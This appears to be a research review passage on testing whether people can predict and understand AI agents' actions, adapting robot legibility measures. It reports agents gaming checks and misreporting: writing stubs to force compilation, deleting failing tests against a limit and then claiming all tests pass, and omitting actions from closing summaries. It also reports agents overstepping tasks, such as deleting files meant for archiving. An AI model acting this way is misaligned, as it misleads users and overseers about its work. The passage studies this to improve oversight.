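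They use a robot that cannot go backwards on a grid to show that a route can be explicable without being predictable, and the reverse. In one version, several equally short routes lead to the goal. All are explicable, because an observer would expect the robot to take a short route. But only one begins with a move that leaves a single way to finish, so only that route is predictable once the robot has made its first move.

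In another version, the observer expects the robot to go straight to the goal, but the robot takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The detour is inexplicable to an observer who doesn't take the arm into account. Once the robot has set off, though, it can't turn back, and the observer can predict the rest of the route.

Similarly, suppose an agent on the shared drive copies every folder to a second location before deleting anything. The user may find this bizarre, since the task was to free up space, but after watching it copy the first six folders, they will have little trouble predicting that it will copy the seventh.

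A tester can ask about explicability after the agent has finished, when there is nothing left to predict, but the answer can change with every action. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a self-driving car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The car's behavior makes sense until the indicator comes on, so a tester who had stopped the car just before then would have recorded a fully explicable plan.

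Explanations can also raise explicability without helping anyone predict what the agent will do. If the agent reports that it copied the folders because it found no backup, its behaviour makes sense, but the user had not predicted it. As in the tea-making study, asking "was this what you expected?" is a poor substitute for asking for a prediction. The question is more useful for finding out which parts of a finished job people would want explained.

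### Asking people to label the steps

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, tried to measure explicability action by action. They assumed that people make sense of a plan by assigning its actions to larger tasks. The observer watches the plan unfold and labels each action with the task it seems to serve, or leaves it blank if it seems to serve none. The score is simple:

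explicability = number of labelled actions ÷ number of all actions

To measure predictability, the observer adds a second label, the task they think will come next. The score is roughly the share of actions after which this guess is right.

In one example, a rover has to store a resource and observe two locations. It drives to a resource and loads it, which an observer would label "collect". The storage area is nearby, so the observer expects "store" next. Instead, the rover drives in another direction, perhaps to observe something. Then it drives straight back, and the observer leaves that action blank.

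The researchers tested the explicability score with a robot that built towers from blocks. The blocks looked the same, but some were heavy and others light. The robot avoided lifting the heavy ones, so its most efficient plan sometimes involved moves that seemed pointless. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers, one the most efficient for the robot and the other chosen for explicability as well as efficiency. They labelled 77.8 per cent of the actions in the most efficient plans and 97.3 per cent in the explicable ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the plans' comprehensibility at an average of 6.92 and 9.65, respectively.

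The only label available was "building tower", so people were in effect only deciding whether each move helped, and never had to say how. They also didn't predict the next task, so the study provides no human evidence for the predictability score. The researchers picked towers for which the most efficient plan was likely to look strange, which probably made the difference larger than usual.

Chakraborti and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people can label an action they didn't expect. A user who was sure the agent would archive last year's exports can still easily label it "freeing space" when the agent deletes them. People may also label based on what they want instead of what they expect. Someone who doesn't want a robot to vacuum while they are asleep may mark the vacuuming as wrong, even though they knew it would happen.

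The labels would still be useful for an AI agent if people wrote them in advance. At each pause, the tester could show the observer a short list, such as "look for duplicates", "archive", "delete" and "none of these", and ask which comes next. This would reduce a long list of commands to a manageable number of steps, and the tester could check the answers against the rest of the trace.

### When the goal is still in doubt

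The colleague who finds the agent's trace without knowing the request does have to infer the goal. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's actions can affect bystanders who have never interacted with it. Auditors may also have to infer the goal if they have the trace but not the request, or have reason to doubt that the agent stuck to the request.

Even the person who set the task can be wrong about what the agent is now trying to do. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and attributed 76 at least partly to the agent pursuing the wrong goal. In one, the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. In another 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond it. Because all the reports describe misuse, they can't show how often agents pursue the wrong goal or go beyond the task.

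Agents also set themselves subgoals when they get stuck. In one case from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of long computer tasks for testing agents, an unexpected prompt got in the agent's way. The agent repeatedly shut down the office program and ignored warnings about recovering documents. Its user would have known the overall goal but had to infer from the trace that the agent was now trying to get rid of the prompt.

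An observer can predict an agent's behaviour correctly and still hold a mistaken belief about its goal. In a simulation in *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024), the observer started 70 per cent sure of the wrong goal. When the agent put too much weight on being predictable, it behaved as the observer expected. This strengthened the observer's mistaken belief, and the agent failed to complete its task.

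Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, brought the three measures into one calculation. Their observer considers several explanations for the behaviour, and also the possibility that none of them is right. This extra "unknown" explanation gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the agent were acting at random. After some actions, the observer updates all the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

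- Explicability is the total probability of every explanation except "unknown".
- Legibility is the total probability of the explanations that have the agent's true goal.
- Predictability is the probability the observer gives to what the agent will actually do next, averaged over all the explanations.

Suppose the colleague assigns a 45 per cent probability to the agent tidying up, 45 per cent to it moving the drive elsewhere, and 10 per cent to "unknown". The agent then lists files by size and looks for duplicates. Suppose the probability of these actions is 20 per cent if the agent is tidying, 5 per cent if it is moving the drive, and 1 per cent if the explanation is unknown. The colleague's updated probabilities are 79, 20 and 1 per cent. If the agent is actually tidying, explicability is 99 per cent and legibility is 79 per cent.

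If the agent had instead emailed files to an outside address, an action with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.01 under the three explanations, the "unknown" explanation would rise to 88 per cent. Explicability would be 12 per cent and legibility 4 per cent. Legibility can never be higher than explicability, because it adds up only some of the same probabilities. So according to this account, an agent cannot make its goal clear by doing something that makes no sense to the observer.

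Sreedharan and colleagues tested this with a robot in an office that might be fetching coffee or mail. They told participants that it might also have other tasks, and added a plant and a bin to the map. The robot took a strange route from which it could still reach the coffee but not the mail. Under the older formulas, which allow only the listed goals, this route should have pointed clearly to coffee. But 27 of 30 people thought the robot was fetching neither. When it took a more sensible route, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee.

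Some participants may have thought the robot was heading for the plant or the bin, since the researchers had placed one of these in the direction of each route. Those participants would have been confident but wrong, rather than unable to find any explanation. In either case, a test that offered only coffee and mail would have hidden what people thought. Dragan and Srinivasa found something similar with their most exaggerated path, and this is a strong reason to include "something else" as an answer whenever a test asks about goals.

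In a smaller study with 22 usable answers, people found the same unexpected route slightly more surprising when the map had more routes close to the one they had expected (8.2 against 7.6 out of 10, p = 0.04). If the same is true of AI agents, an agent that deletes old files would surprise users more when there is an archive folder right next to those files.

More recent work has made legible plans easier to generate, but has not settled whether they help people. The method in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* uses existing software to generate up to 200 plans for a task, then picks the one that best distinguishes the true goal from three others. It can also penalise long plans. Without that penalty, the most legible block-stacking plans were about six times as long as the shortest, partly because repeating certain actions kept making the goal clearer. The tests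 used a formula as the observer, so they show how legibility affects the plans but not what a person would understand from them.

### Asking about a named thing

Users often care less about the agent's plan than about whether it will leave something alone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students listed their concerns before using a general-purpose agent. Fifteen chose security and unintended actions, and 14 chose the privacy of their files or accounts. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study were also more wary of granting access to sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the intended scope.

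A tester can turn such a concern into a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the agent delete anything in the folder called Contracts?" The user can answer without predicting forty commands, and the answer is easy to check against a complete record. The wording has to be exact, because a word like "touch" could mean opening, changing, deleting or sending a file. The question also has to cover the whole run. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that shares the user's address with a restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another restaurant. Someone who looked only at the final booking would not know that the first restaurant had the address.

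Knowing which side effects to ask about is difficult. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that people often can't anticipate unrequested side effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart, before an agent attempts the task. Asking about broader categories helps to some extent. Among the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42 per cent involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. The question "Will it change anything outside the shared drive?" would cover many such cases without listing every file. An open question, such as "What else might it change?", could cover some of the rest, but the answers would be harder to score.

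## Assumptions of the robot models that fail for software agents

A robot arm reaching for a bottle is fairly easy to model. Most people have a similar idea of an efficient reach, there are only two or three bottles to choose from, and everyone can see which one the arm picks up. The arm works alone and moves slowly enough to watch, and it can make an ambiguous path clearer by swinging out a little, with almost no loss of efficiency. The robot formulas and experiments rely on these conditions. An agent on a shared drive may meet none of them, and each unmet condition would distort test results differently.

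### No default idea of efficiency

The formulas need a cost function that observers roughly share, and roboticists often use path length. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses it, and *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives it as an example. People's varied expectations of HERB showed that path length can be a poor choice for a complicated arm, but it is a sensible starting point for anything that travels from one place to another.

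Chakraborti and colleagues explain that researchers can usually assume that observers expect shorter paths when a robot moves, but have no such default for task plans. People's expectations about tasks can differ vastly, so researchers have to learn them, and a model learned from a crowd may not fit any one user. Observers also have to be able to work out the efficient plan. Anyone can picture a straight line to a bottle, but a user may not know the facts that an efficient plan depends on, such as that the shared drive is full of duplicates. Almost all the planning research that Chakraborti and colleagues reviewed assumed a perfectly rational observer.

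For a software task, "shorter" could mean fewer commands, less waiting, a smaller bill or less risk. Suppose an agent can free space with one delete command, or with three commands that set up an archive elsewhere, move the files and check them. If the cost is the number of commands and β is 1, the t-predictability formula gives deletion a probability of 88 per cent. If the user also counts the risk of losing files as equal to four extra commands, that probability drops to 12 per cent. The two cost functions give opposite predictions, and the task doesn't show which one the user has in mind.

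If observers have no shared expectation for a formula to capture, their answers in a test would be scattered before they have seen any actions, and each observer would have a sensible reason. If most of them instead give the same wrong answer, they share an expectation and the agent departs from it. Average accuracy could be equally low in both cases, so a tester should also report how much observers agree with each other.

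One alternative is to learn the observer model from data, as *SLOT-V* (2022) proposes for robot arms, instead of designing it by hand. Pagliarani and colleagues, who call the shared-cost assumption "convenient but restrictive", suggest collecting the movements people would choose or endorse, and fitting a probability distribution to them. They would then adjust it using the occasions on which people stepped in to correct the robot:

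P(behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour in demonstrations) × P(nobody intervenes)

Suppose 60 per cent of users would archive the old exports and 40 per cent would delete them. When an agent does the job, users let it carry on 90 per cent of the time if it archives and 30 per cent if it deletes. The products are 0.54 and 0.12, so the adjusted probability of archiving is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82 per cent.

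Inferring what people expect from their interventions and demonstrations is only a proposal even for robots, and it is harder to justify for software. A person standing next to a robot arm sees what it does, so their not intervening is some evidence that they approve. But a user who isn't looking at a software agent's trace won't intervene whatever the agent does, and this could be mistaken for approval. Demonstrations can also mislead, because people may expect an agent to work differently from how they would. A tester could avoid both problems by asking people to write down what they expect the agent to do before it starts, and using the cost formula only for comparison.

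### Goals missing from the list

To calculate legibility, a researcher first has to list the possible goals, even with newer measures. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), which concerns robots that a person and a computer steer together, scores each action separately. It compares how likely the action is under the inferred goal with how likely it is under the most easily confused alternative.

Suppose an agent measures the size of every folder. This action has a probability of 0.30 if the goal is to free space and 0.05 if the goal is to move the drive elsewhere, a ratio of 6 to 1. The tester then adds a third possible goal, finding out who uses the most storage, under which the probability is also 0.30. The ratio of the first goal to the third is only 1 to 1, so the action no longer identifies the goal, although the agent has done nothing different. A multiple-choice test for people has the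 same weakness, because observers will do well if the wrong answers are implausible and badly if they are close to the right one.

A software agent's goals can also overlap. It can free space and tidy the folders at the same time, whereas a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles picks up only that one. Chakraborti and colleagues note that people usually don't specify goals fully and that goals need not exclude each other. If a formula makes the probabilities of the goals add up to one, growing confidence in "tidying" lowers the probability of "freeing space", even if the agent is doing both.

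Even a written request may allow an interpretation that nobody would have listed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude, Anthropic's AI, to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. At one point the instruction was to get all the code packages to compile, the step that turns code into a working program. Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with stubs, placeholders that don't do the function's job. A tester might have offered observers several orders in which to fix the errors without thinking to include stubs as an option.

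This failure would show up as many "something else" answers. If the test didn't offer that option, accuracy would change when the tester rewrote the incorrect options. A tester could start with a small pilot in which observers describe the goal in their own words, then build the options from those descriptions. Where goals overlap, observers could separately rate how likely each one is.

An agent's goal may also change during a run. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) presents a model that allows the goal to change, but only within a finite list. The simplest equivalent in a test with people is to ask them about the goal at every pause and compare each answer with what the agent was working on at that moment.

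### Endings that do not give the answer

Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that every viewer is certain of the robot arm's goal by the end of the video, because the goal is obvious once the arm has grasped a bottle. Under that assumption, a viewer who guesses wrong halfway through restarts with a zero chance of being right, but gets credit for a 50 per cent chance by the three-quarter mark. If the user of a software agent never learns its goal, they should not get that credit.

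Some users don't notice when an AI agent causes harm. Among incident reports that recorded whether the affected user noticed, Zhong and colleagues found that 83 per cent of users noticed immediately, 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent remained unaware. The true share who notice is probably lower, since people rarely report a loss they don't know about.

Checking that the task is finished does not solve this. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often appeared to complete their work while doing things that a check of the end result would miss. Agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of cases on file-management tasks, and created unrequested test and drafting scripts in up to 79 per cent of runs on system tasks. These are the highest rates, so they don't describe a typical agent.

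The agent's closing message may not help either. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a sample audit of a coding session in which the user wanted the agent to fix how a program reads dates:

| What the agent did | Did the request cover it? | Did the agent mention it at the end? | How far it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed the date bug | Yes | Yes | This was the task |
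| Reformatted the file and renamed three functions | No | Yes | Easy to undo |
| Deleted two failing tests | No, and it broke an explicit limit | No | Recoverable from the version history |
| Set a time zone in the automatic checks | No | Yes | Affected the whole team |

The agent reported in its closing message that all tests now passed. A user would assume that the fix had worked, but two of the tests no longer existed. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes a similar omission involving project files that carry information for coding agents from one session to the next. In 18 sessions, the agent called such a file an attack in its reasoning, but it named it in only four of the final messages.

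Thorough testing can miss faults too. The Rust version of Bun passed its test suite, which makes more than a million checks, before Sumner accepted it. Nineteen faults that the old version did not have appeared afterwards, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. The line always runs in Zig, but Rust leaves it out of the finished program, along with a step that the program needed. Someone could have predicted that line word for word without foreseeing the fault.

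In the test data, accuracy would stay below 100 per cent even after observers had seen everything a user would see. A tester therefore needs an answer key that doesn't come from the agent's own account, for example a comparison of the drive before and after the run. It would also help to ask observers at the end, "What has changed?", and score their answers instead of assuming they are right. The formal model of Lepers and colleagues is closer to this situation, because its observer knows when the task has ended but not necessarily which of several endings occurred.

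Endings that reveal little may also stop users from learning an agent's quirks. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people need explicable behaviour less as they get used to these quirks, but people can only get used to quirks they have discovered.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Robot experiments can run at the viewer's pace. Dragan and Srinivasa slowed their videos so that people's reaction times would matter less. An AI agent can work so fast that a slowed test no longer resembles what its user experiences.

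The Bun translation is an extreme case. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and translating it took 11 days under one engineer. Sumner, who works for Anthropic and was using an unreleased version of its model, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Someone reading one line per second would need almost 22 minutes to read one minute's output. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds.

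Sumner read samples of the output rather than trying to follow all this line by line. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. Sumner looked for recurring problems and changed the instructions when something went wrong. After the agents started writing stubs, for instance, Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. Someone supervising agents this way needs to predict what a set of instructions will lead to over the next few hours, and gains little from predicting the next command.

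Observers who watch an agent's trace at full speed may predict its behaviour no better than they would from the task description alone (the baseline). Pausing the trace and giving them unlimited time may raise their accuracy far above what any user would manage at work. A tester could run both versions. If people do well only with unlimited time, the agent's behaviour is understandable in principle but too fast to follow.

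Pausing at milestones would probably be closer to how people want to supervise. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small and consists mostly of veteran programmers. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, the most common concern, so they did not assume that milestone checks would catch everything.

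Speed also affects the legibility score, which gives more weight to earlier moments. A robot arm moves fairly steadily, so clock time is a reasonable measure of its progress. The Bun agents worked in bursts, saving hundreds of changes in some hours and one or two in others, and a single slow search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes. A score based on clock time would count those idle minutes as part of the behaviour. Counting meaningful steps instead would avoid this.

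### Several agents at once

The robot formulas attribute everything the observer sees to one agent with one goal. Sumner set several agents to work on all 1,448 of Bun's source files and ran into trouble about two minutes later. One agent ran a command that sets unsaved changes aside, another ran the command that restores them, and then came a command that discards them. An observer could probably have predicted each of these ordinary commands from a single agent's trace, but together they disrupted all the agents' work because the agents shared the same files.

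In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, the teams that benefited from legible behaviour were pairs of simulated agents, a leader and a follower. In one task, they had to collect six pieces of food on a grid. Only the leader knew the order, and each piece took both agents to pick up, so the follower had to infer the next target from the leader's movements. The researchers compared a leader that took the most efficient route with one that moved to make its target clear. They ran 250 simulations of each on seven sizes of grid.

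With the legible leader, the follower identified each target up to one step sooner on the smaller grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest. The team also finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. The benefit was less consistent when two hunters had to catch seven prey that ran away from them. On the smallest grid, the team with the legible leader needed about 90 steps instead of 113, but the two larger grids showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that a leader that spends time signalling gives the prey more opportunity to cluster.

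No people took part in these simulations. The follower was a program that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and watched only one leader. The results suggest that agents on a shared drive might work together better if they made their intentions clear to each other, but don't show that a person could follow the whole team.

If observers predict each agent's actions well but get the final state of the shared files wrong, the difficulty lies in how the agents interact. A tester could detect this by asking observers what will happen to a particular folder, whichever agent touches it, and comparing how well they predict a single agent and a team on the same task. Designers can also limit how agents affect each other. Sumner banned the commands that had caused the trouble and divided the agents between four separate copies of the code. This probably also made the team easier to predict, although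 nobody measured it.

### The cost of a hint

A robot arm that swings out to make its goal clear uses slightly more time and energy, but the detour makes no difference once the arm has grasped the bottle. A software agent's extra action can have lasting effects. If the agent creates an archive folder early to show what it is planning, the folder may also appear on colleagues' computers, set off a backup or disrupt a program that reads the drive.

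An action that serves only to show intent is one the task did not need. The sample audit of the coding session suggests that the agent should still tell the user about such an action, and that the user should be able to undo it easily. The time-zone setting would fail this test, even though the agent disclosed it, because it affected people not involved in the request.

Unlike the silent arm in the experiments, agents can announce what they are about to do. Chakraborti and colleagues describe legible and predictable behaviour as a special case of signalling, for situations where explicit communication is undesirable. They add that showing people upcoming actions can help considerably. Software agents have at least three possible equivalents of the exaggerated reach, though the robot experiments provide no direct evidence that these would work.

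The agent could take reversible steps first. Before deleting the old video exports, it could move them into a folder labelled "to be deleted on Friday". The user would see the plan while the files were still recoverable. But moving files can break links to them, and the drive stays full until Friday.

A more direct option would be a preview, where the agent lists the files it intends to delete and waits for the user to agree. A tester would need to ask for predictions before and after the preview, because afterwards the user may just be repeating the list. The tester should also compare the preview with what actually changed, because a command that exposes a private key while building a program could look harmless in a preview.

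The agent could also work on a copy and show the user the differences before replacing the original. Programmers routinely do this, and the Bun translation stayed separate from the main version until its tests passed. But copies take up space. Sumner could not give every agent its own copy because the disk would have filled up, and making copies on a shared drive that is already short of space could defeat the purpose. Working on a copy also cannot contain the effects of sending an email.

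If a hint works, people will predict the agent better, but the agent may also make more unrequested changes. A tester should therefore run the task with and without the hint and count both correct predictions and unrequested changes.

### What carries over

Asking people for a prediction before they know the outcome does not depend on any of the six assumptions. It needs no cost function, and it works with open-ended answers and any number of agents, as long as the tester has a complete record to check the answers against. Asking beforehand may matter even more for software agents than it did in the tea-making study, because agents usually finish with a confident summary, and a user who has just read that all tests pass will find it hard to remember what they had expected.

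Separating known from unknown goals also still makes sense. The model by Lepers and colleagues does this, and for predictability it lets the observer infer either the next action or the next state of the world. Allowing both is useful for software, where a user may foresee a command but not its effect. A tester could ask people who have read the request what the agent will do or change, and ask people who have not read it what the agent is trying to achieve. The tester would need separate groups because people can't set aside a request they have already read.

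A tester could also ask people who know the request what they think the agent is now trying to do, to find out whether they would notice it drifting from its task. This question should come after they make their prediction, because it could make them suspect that something has gone wrong.

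## Deciding what the observer is shown

People see a robot arm's motion directly, but a designer chooses what the user of an AI agent sees. One product might list every command the agent runs, while another shows a progress bar and the word "Working". If people predict the first agent better, the agent itself may be more predictable, or its display may give them more information. A prediction test measures the agent and its display together, so to study one, a tester has to keep the other constant.

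### Separating the agent from the display

To compare displays, a tester can record one run and show it to different people in different ways. A recording is necessary because the agent might do something else if it ran again. To compare agents, the tester can give them the same task and present their traces in the same format. These invented accuracy figures show why both comparisons matter:

| | Progress bar | List of commands |
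|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 70% |
| Agent B | 48% | 52% |

Suppose agent A comes with the list and agent B with the progress bar. A test of the two products as sold would find a gap of 22 points. The gap would be 2 points if both had the progress bar and 18 if both had the list. The list helps people predict A but hardly helps them predict B, perhaps because B jumps between folders in no obvious order. Each person should see a given run only once, because afterwards they know how it ends.

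Many agents also comment on their work as they go. These comments are part of both the agent's behavior and what the observer reads, so an agent that announces each step may be easier to predict even if its actions are no more regular than another agent's. To measure this effect, the tester can show the traces with comments to one group of people and without comments to another.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) compared two displays of the same traces. They recorded Hermes, an open-source agent, working on two research tasks. Eight people answered questions about the recordings, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Each person read one recording in AgentGUI, which has a timeline and a feed that visually separates kinds of action, and another in Hermes's own dashboard. Both displays contained the same categories of information.

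People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93 per cent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, although one score of 50 per cent widened that gap. The study was small, and the researchers who built AgentGUI also wrote the questions. All the answers were in the recordings, so the study measured how well people could look things up. Cutting the recordings off partway and asking what came next would turn it into a prediction test.

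*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with language models as the readers. Its benchmark tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices that an agent never raised with its user. One part uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session risks deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The models read either the original record or a version that grouped the same evidence by task. Seven of the eight models scored higher at identifying the choice with the grouped version, but the highest score was still only 0.518 out of 1.

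### What each display reveals and hides

A tester has at least six options, which suit different purposes:

| Display | What it reveals | What it hides | Cost to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed interface | What users can see in practice | Anything the designer left out or put behind a click | The same as in normal use |
| Full trace | Every recorded action and result | Effects that the tools did not report | High, and grows with the run |
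| Screen recording | What appeared in windows and on web pages | Commands and file changes that happened off screen | As long as the run, unless sped up |
| Plan stated in advance | The steps the agent intends to take | Changes of course and unplanned steps | Low |
| Generated summary | The main actions and results | Most individual actions | Low, unless the reader checks it |
| Agent's own explanation | Stated reasons for an action | Whether those reasons led to the action | Low to moderate |

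To measure how well users can predict a product, testers should show observers the deployed interface. Observers should be able to do whatever users can do, including opening a detailed log, and the tester should record whether they open it. Users may miss information that is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it instead, and only three of the six users noticed.

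**Full traces** are suited to measuring how predictable an agent is when the display leaves out as little as possible, but they are long. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions with coding agents, and a typical session contained 59 actions. Labels can make such a trace easier to skim. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) developed a vocabulary of 10 broad actions and 46 narrower ones, and a tool that uses it to label and summarise traces. Two people who independently labelled 20 new sentences mostly agreed on the broad actions (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

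These labels distinguish kinds of activity, such as planning, reasoning and executing. Deleting a folder and archiving it would presumably both count as executing, so they could not replace task-specific labels such as "archive" and "delete". Gao and colleagues used their labels to compare agents, not to help people predict what an agent will do.

Screen recordings can expose errors in the written log. One participant in the Magentic-UI study had added garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. But a recording may show nothing when an agent deletes files with a typed command. Occasional screenshots are quicker to review than a full recording but can miss the important moment. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to retake some screenshots by hand because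 the agent had captured the page before it loaded.

**Plans** are quick to read and seem well suited to the question "How will the agent finish?", but agents don't always follow them. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with the actions, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of the planned steps. The typical plan also had only six steps, so even an agent that followed it closely would take many actions the plan did not mention.

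The 28 per cent is a rough estimate. The comparison used six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would still count as following its plan. But the language model that extracted the plans also added steps (a check by hand found that 33 of 171 were not in the text), which probably made agents seem to follow their plans less closely than they did.

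As with a preview, observers may just repeat the plan as their prediction. They will then predict well when the agent follows the plan and badly when it doesn't, so a tester should report the two cases separately. If the plan is to move the old video exports to an archive, but the agent finds the archive full and deletes them, people who read the plan may predict less accurately than people who never saw it.

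### Who writes the summary, and from what

A summary shown at a pause point must be based only on the actions up to that point, because a summary of the whole run may give away the ending. The agent's closing message comes too late to help observers predict the run it describes, but they could read it before predicting the agent's next run on a similar task.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, across 5,115 sessions, such a closing message referred to about one action in eleven. They also gave a language model only the message and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 out of 1 for agreement with the log.

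Both figures largely reflect the length of the messages. A typical message made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four accurate claims about 59 actions would therefore cover only 7 per cent of them and score just 0.13. Being short doesn't make a message misleading, but some of the individual claims are more worrying. One message included the claim that all tests passed, although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them.

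The study also found that the more an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing message resembled the plan instead of the actions. Some of this pattern results from how resemblance was measured, because if every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, no message can match the plan better than it matches the log. But if the rest of the pattern is real, closing messages are least helpful for learning how an agent behaves when it departs from its plan.

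A separate system can write the summary instead of the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns a trace into a structured report and then into a short narrative. The system breaks the user's request into requirements. For each step, it records whether the agent acted as though a requirement was settled and whether the trace contained evidence for that. In the shared drive example, such a report could flag that the agent deleted files as though they were backed up, with no sign that it had checked.

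The researchers applied the system to 548 traces of agents that answer questions using tools, and human evaluators assessed the results for 32 of them. The evaluators judged all the system's narratives at least partly faithful to the trace. For comparison, the same language model also wrote narratives from the raw traces, without the structured report. The evaluators judged 46 per cent of these unfaithful but 73 per cent sufficiently complete. A narrative can evidently seem complete while getting the run wrong, and a reader without the trace would be unlikely to notice. The language model was small and cheap, so a stronger model might do better. The evaluators rated the quality of the narratives and did not use them to predict anything.

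### Which explanations help with prediction

Some explanations help much more than others. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several types of explanation, using single answers instead of agents. Three small language models each answered a question about a passage. Another language model then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, first without an explanation of the first answer and then with one. Hong and Roth counted how often the prediction exactly matched the model's answer across 1,204 pairs of questions.

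| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written out before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | about 2 |
| The single most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Quoting the most influential sentence in a stiff template helped a lot, but the fluent rewriting added almost nothing, so good prose was not what made an explanation useful here.

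The large gain from written-out reasoning also needs careful interpretation. The researchers gave the predictor one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which would have helped predict any model's answers.

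The same could happen with an agent. If an agent comments that last year's video exports are duplicates, people can more easily predict what any sensible agent would do with them. To find out how much an explanation reveals about this particular agent, a tester could replace it with one that a different agent wrote for the same task. If people predict the original agent's actions just as well, what they learned from its explanation was mostly about the drive.

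Written reasoning can also mislead an observer because it reads as though each step led to the next, but the model may not have relied on a step that seems essential. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed one earlier sentence from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence had the same meaning as the old one, the removed sentence had not influenced it. An observer could therefore base a prediction on a sentence that had no effect on that later step.

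### Signals that people misread

Agents can also use brief signals, such as a coloured icon or a badge, which take almost no effort to read. Research on robots shows that people can easily misunderstand a signal they have seen. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, tested a wheeled robot that communicated either with a strip of lights or through a small humanoid robot mounted on top, which could speak, point and turn its head. They showed videos to 97 people online and the real robot to 139 visitors at a museum in Munich. After each message, people chose its meaning from a list of six.

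When the robot announced a turn with a moving yellow light, 33 per cent of answers were right, compared with 77 per cent when the humanoid looked to the left, pointed and said "Turning left". A flashing white light was meant to attract attention, and 39 per cent understood it that way, while 85 per cent understood a wave and a spoken request. A pulsing red light for an error did much better than the other two lights, at 77 per cent, presumably because people already associate red with warnings. The participants were there to watch the robot and answer questions about it, so they probably saw most of the signals they misunderstood.

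In one case, lights scored higher than speech, but the difference may have more to do with the list of answers than with the messages. When something blocked its way, the robot pulsed red, and 77 per cent of people chose "error", which counted as correct. When the humanoid instead pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it, only 54 per cent chose "error". The list had no option for a blocked path, and "tried to get attention" is a reasonable description of a robot asking for help.

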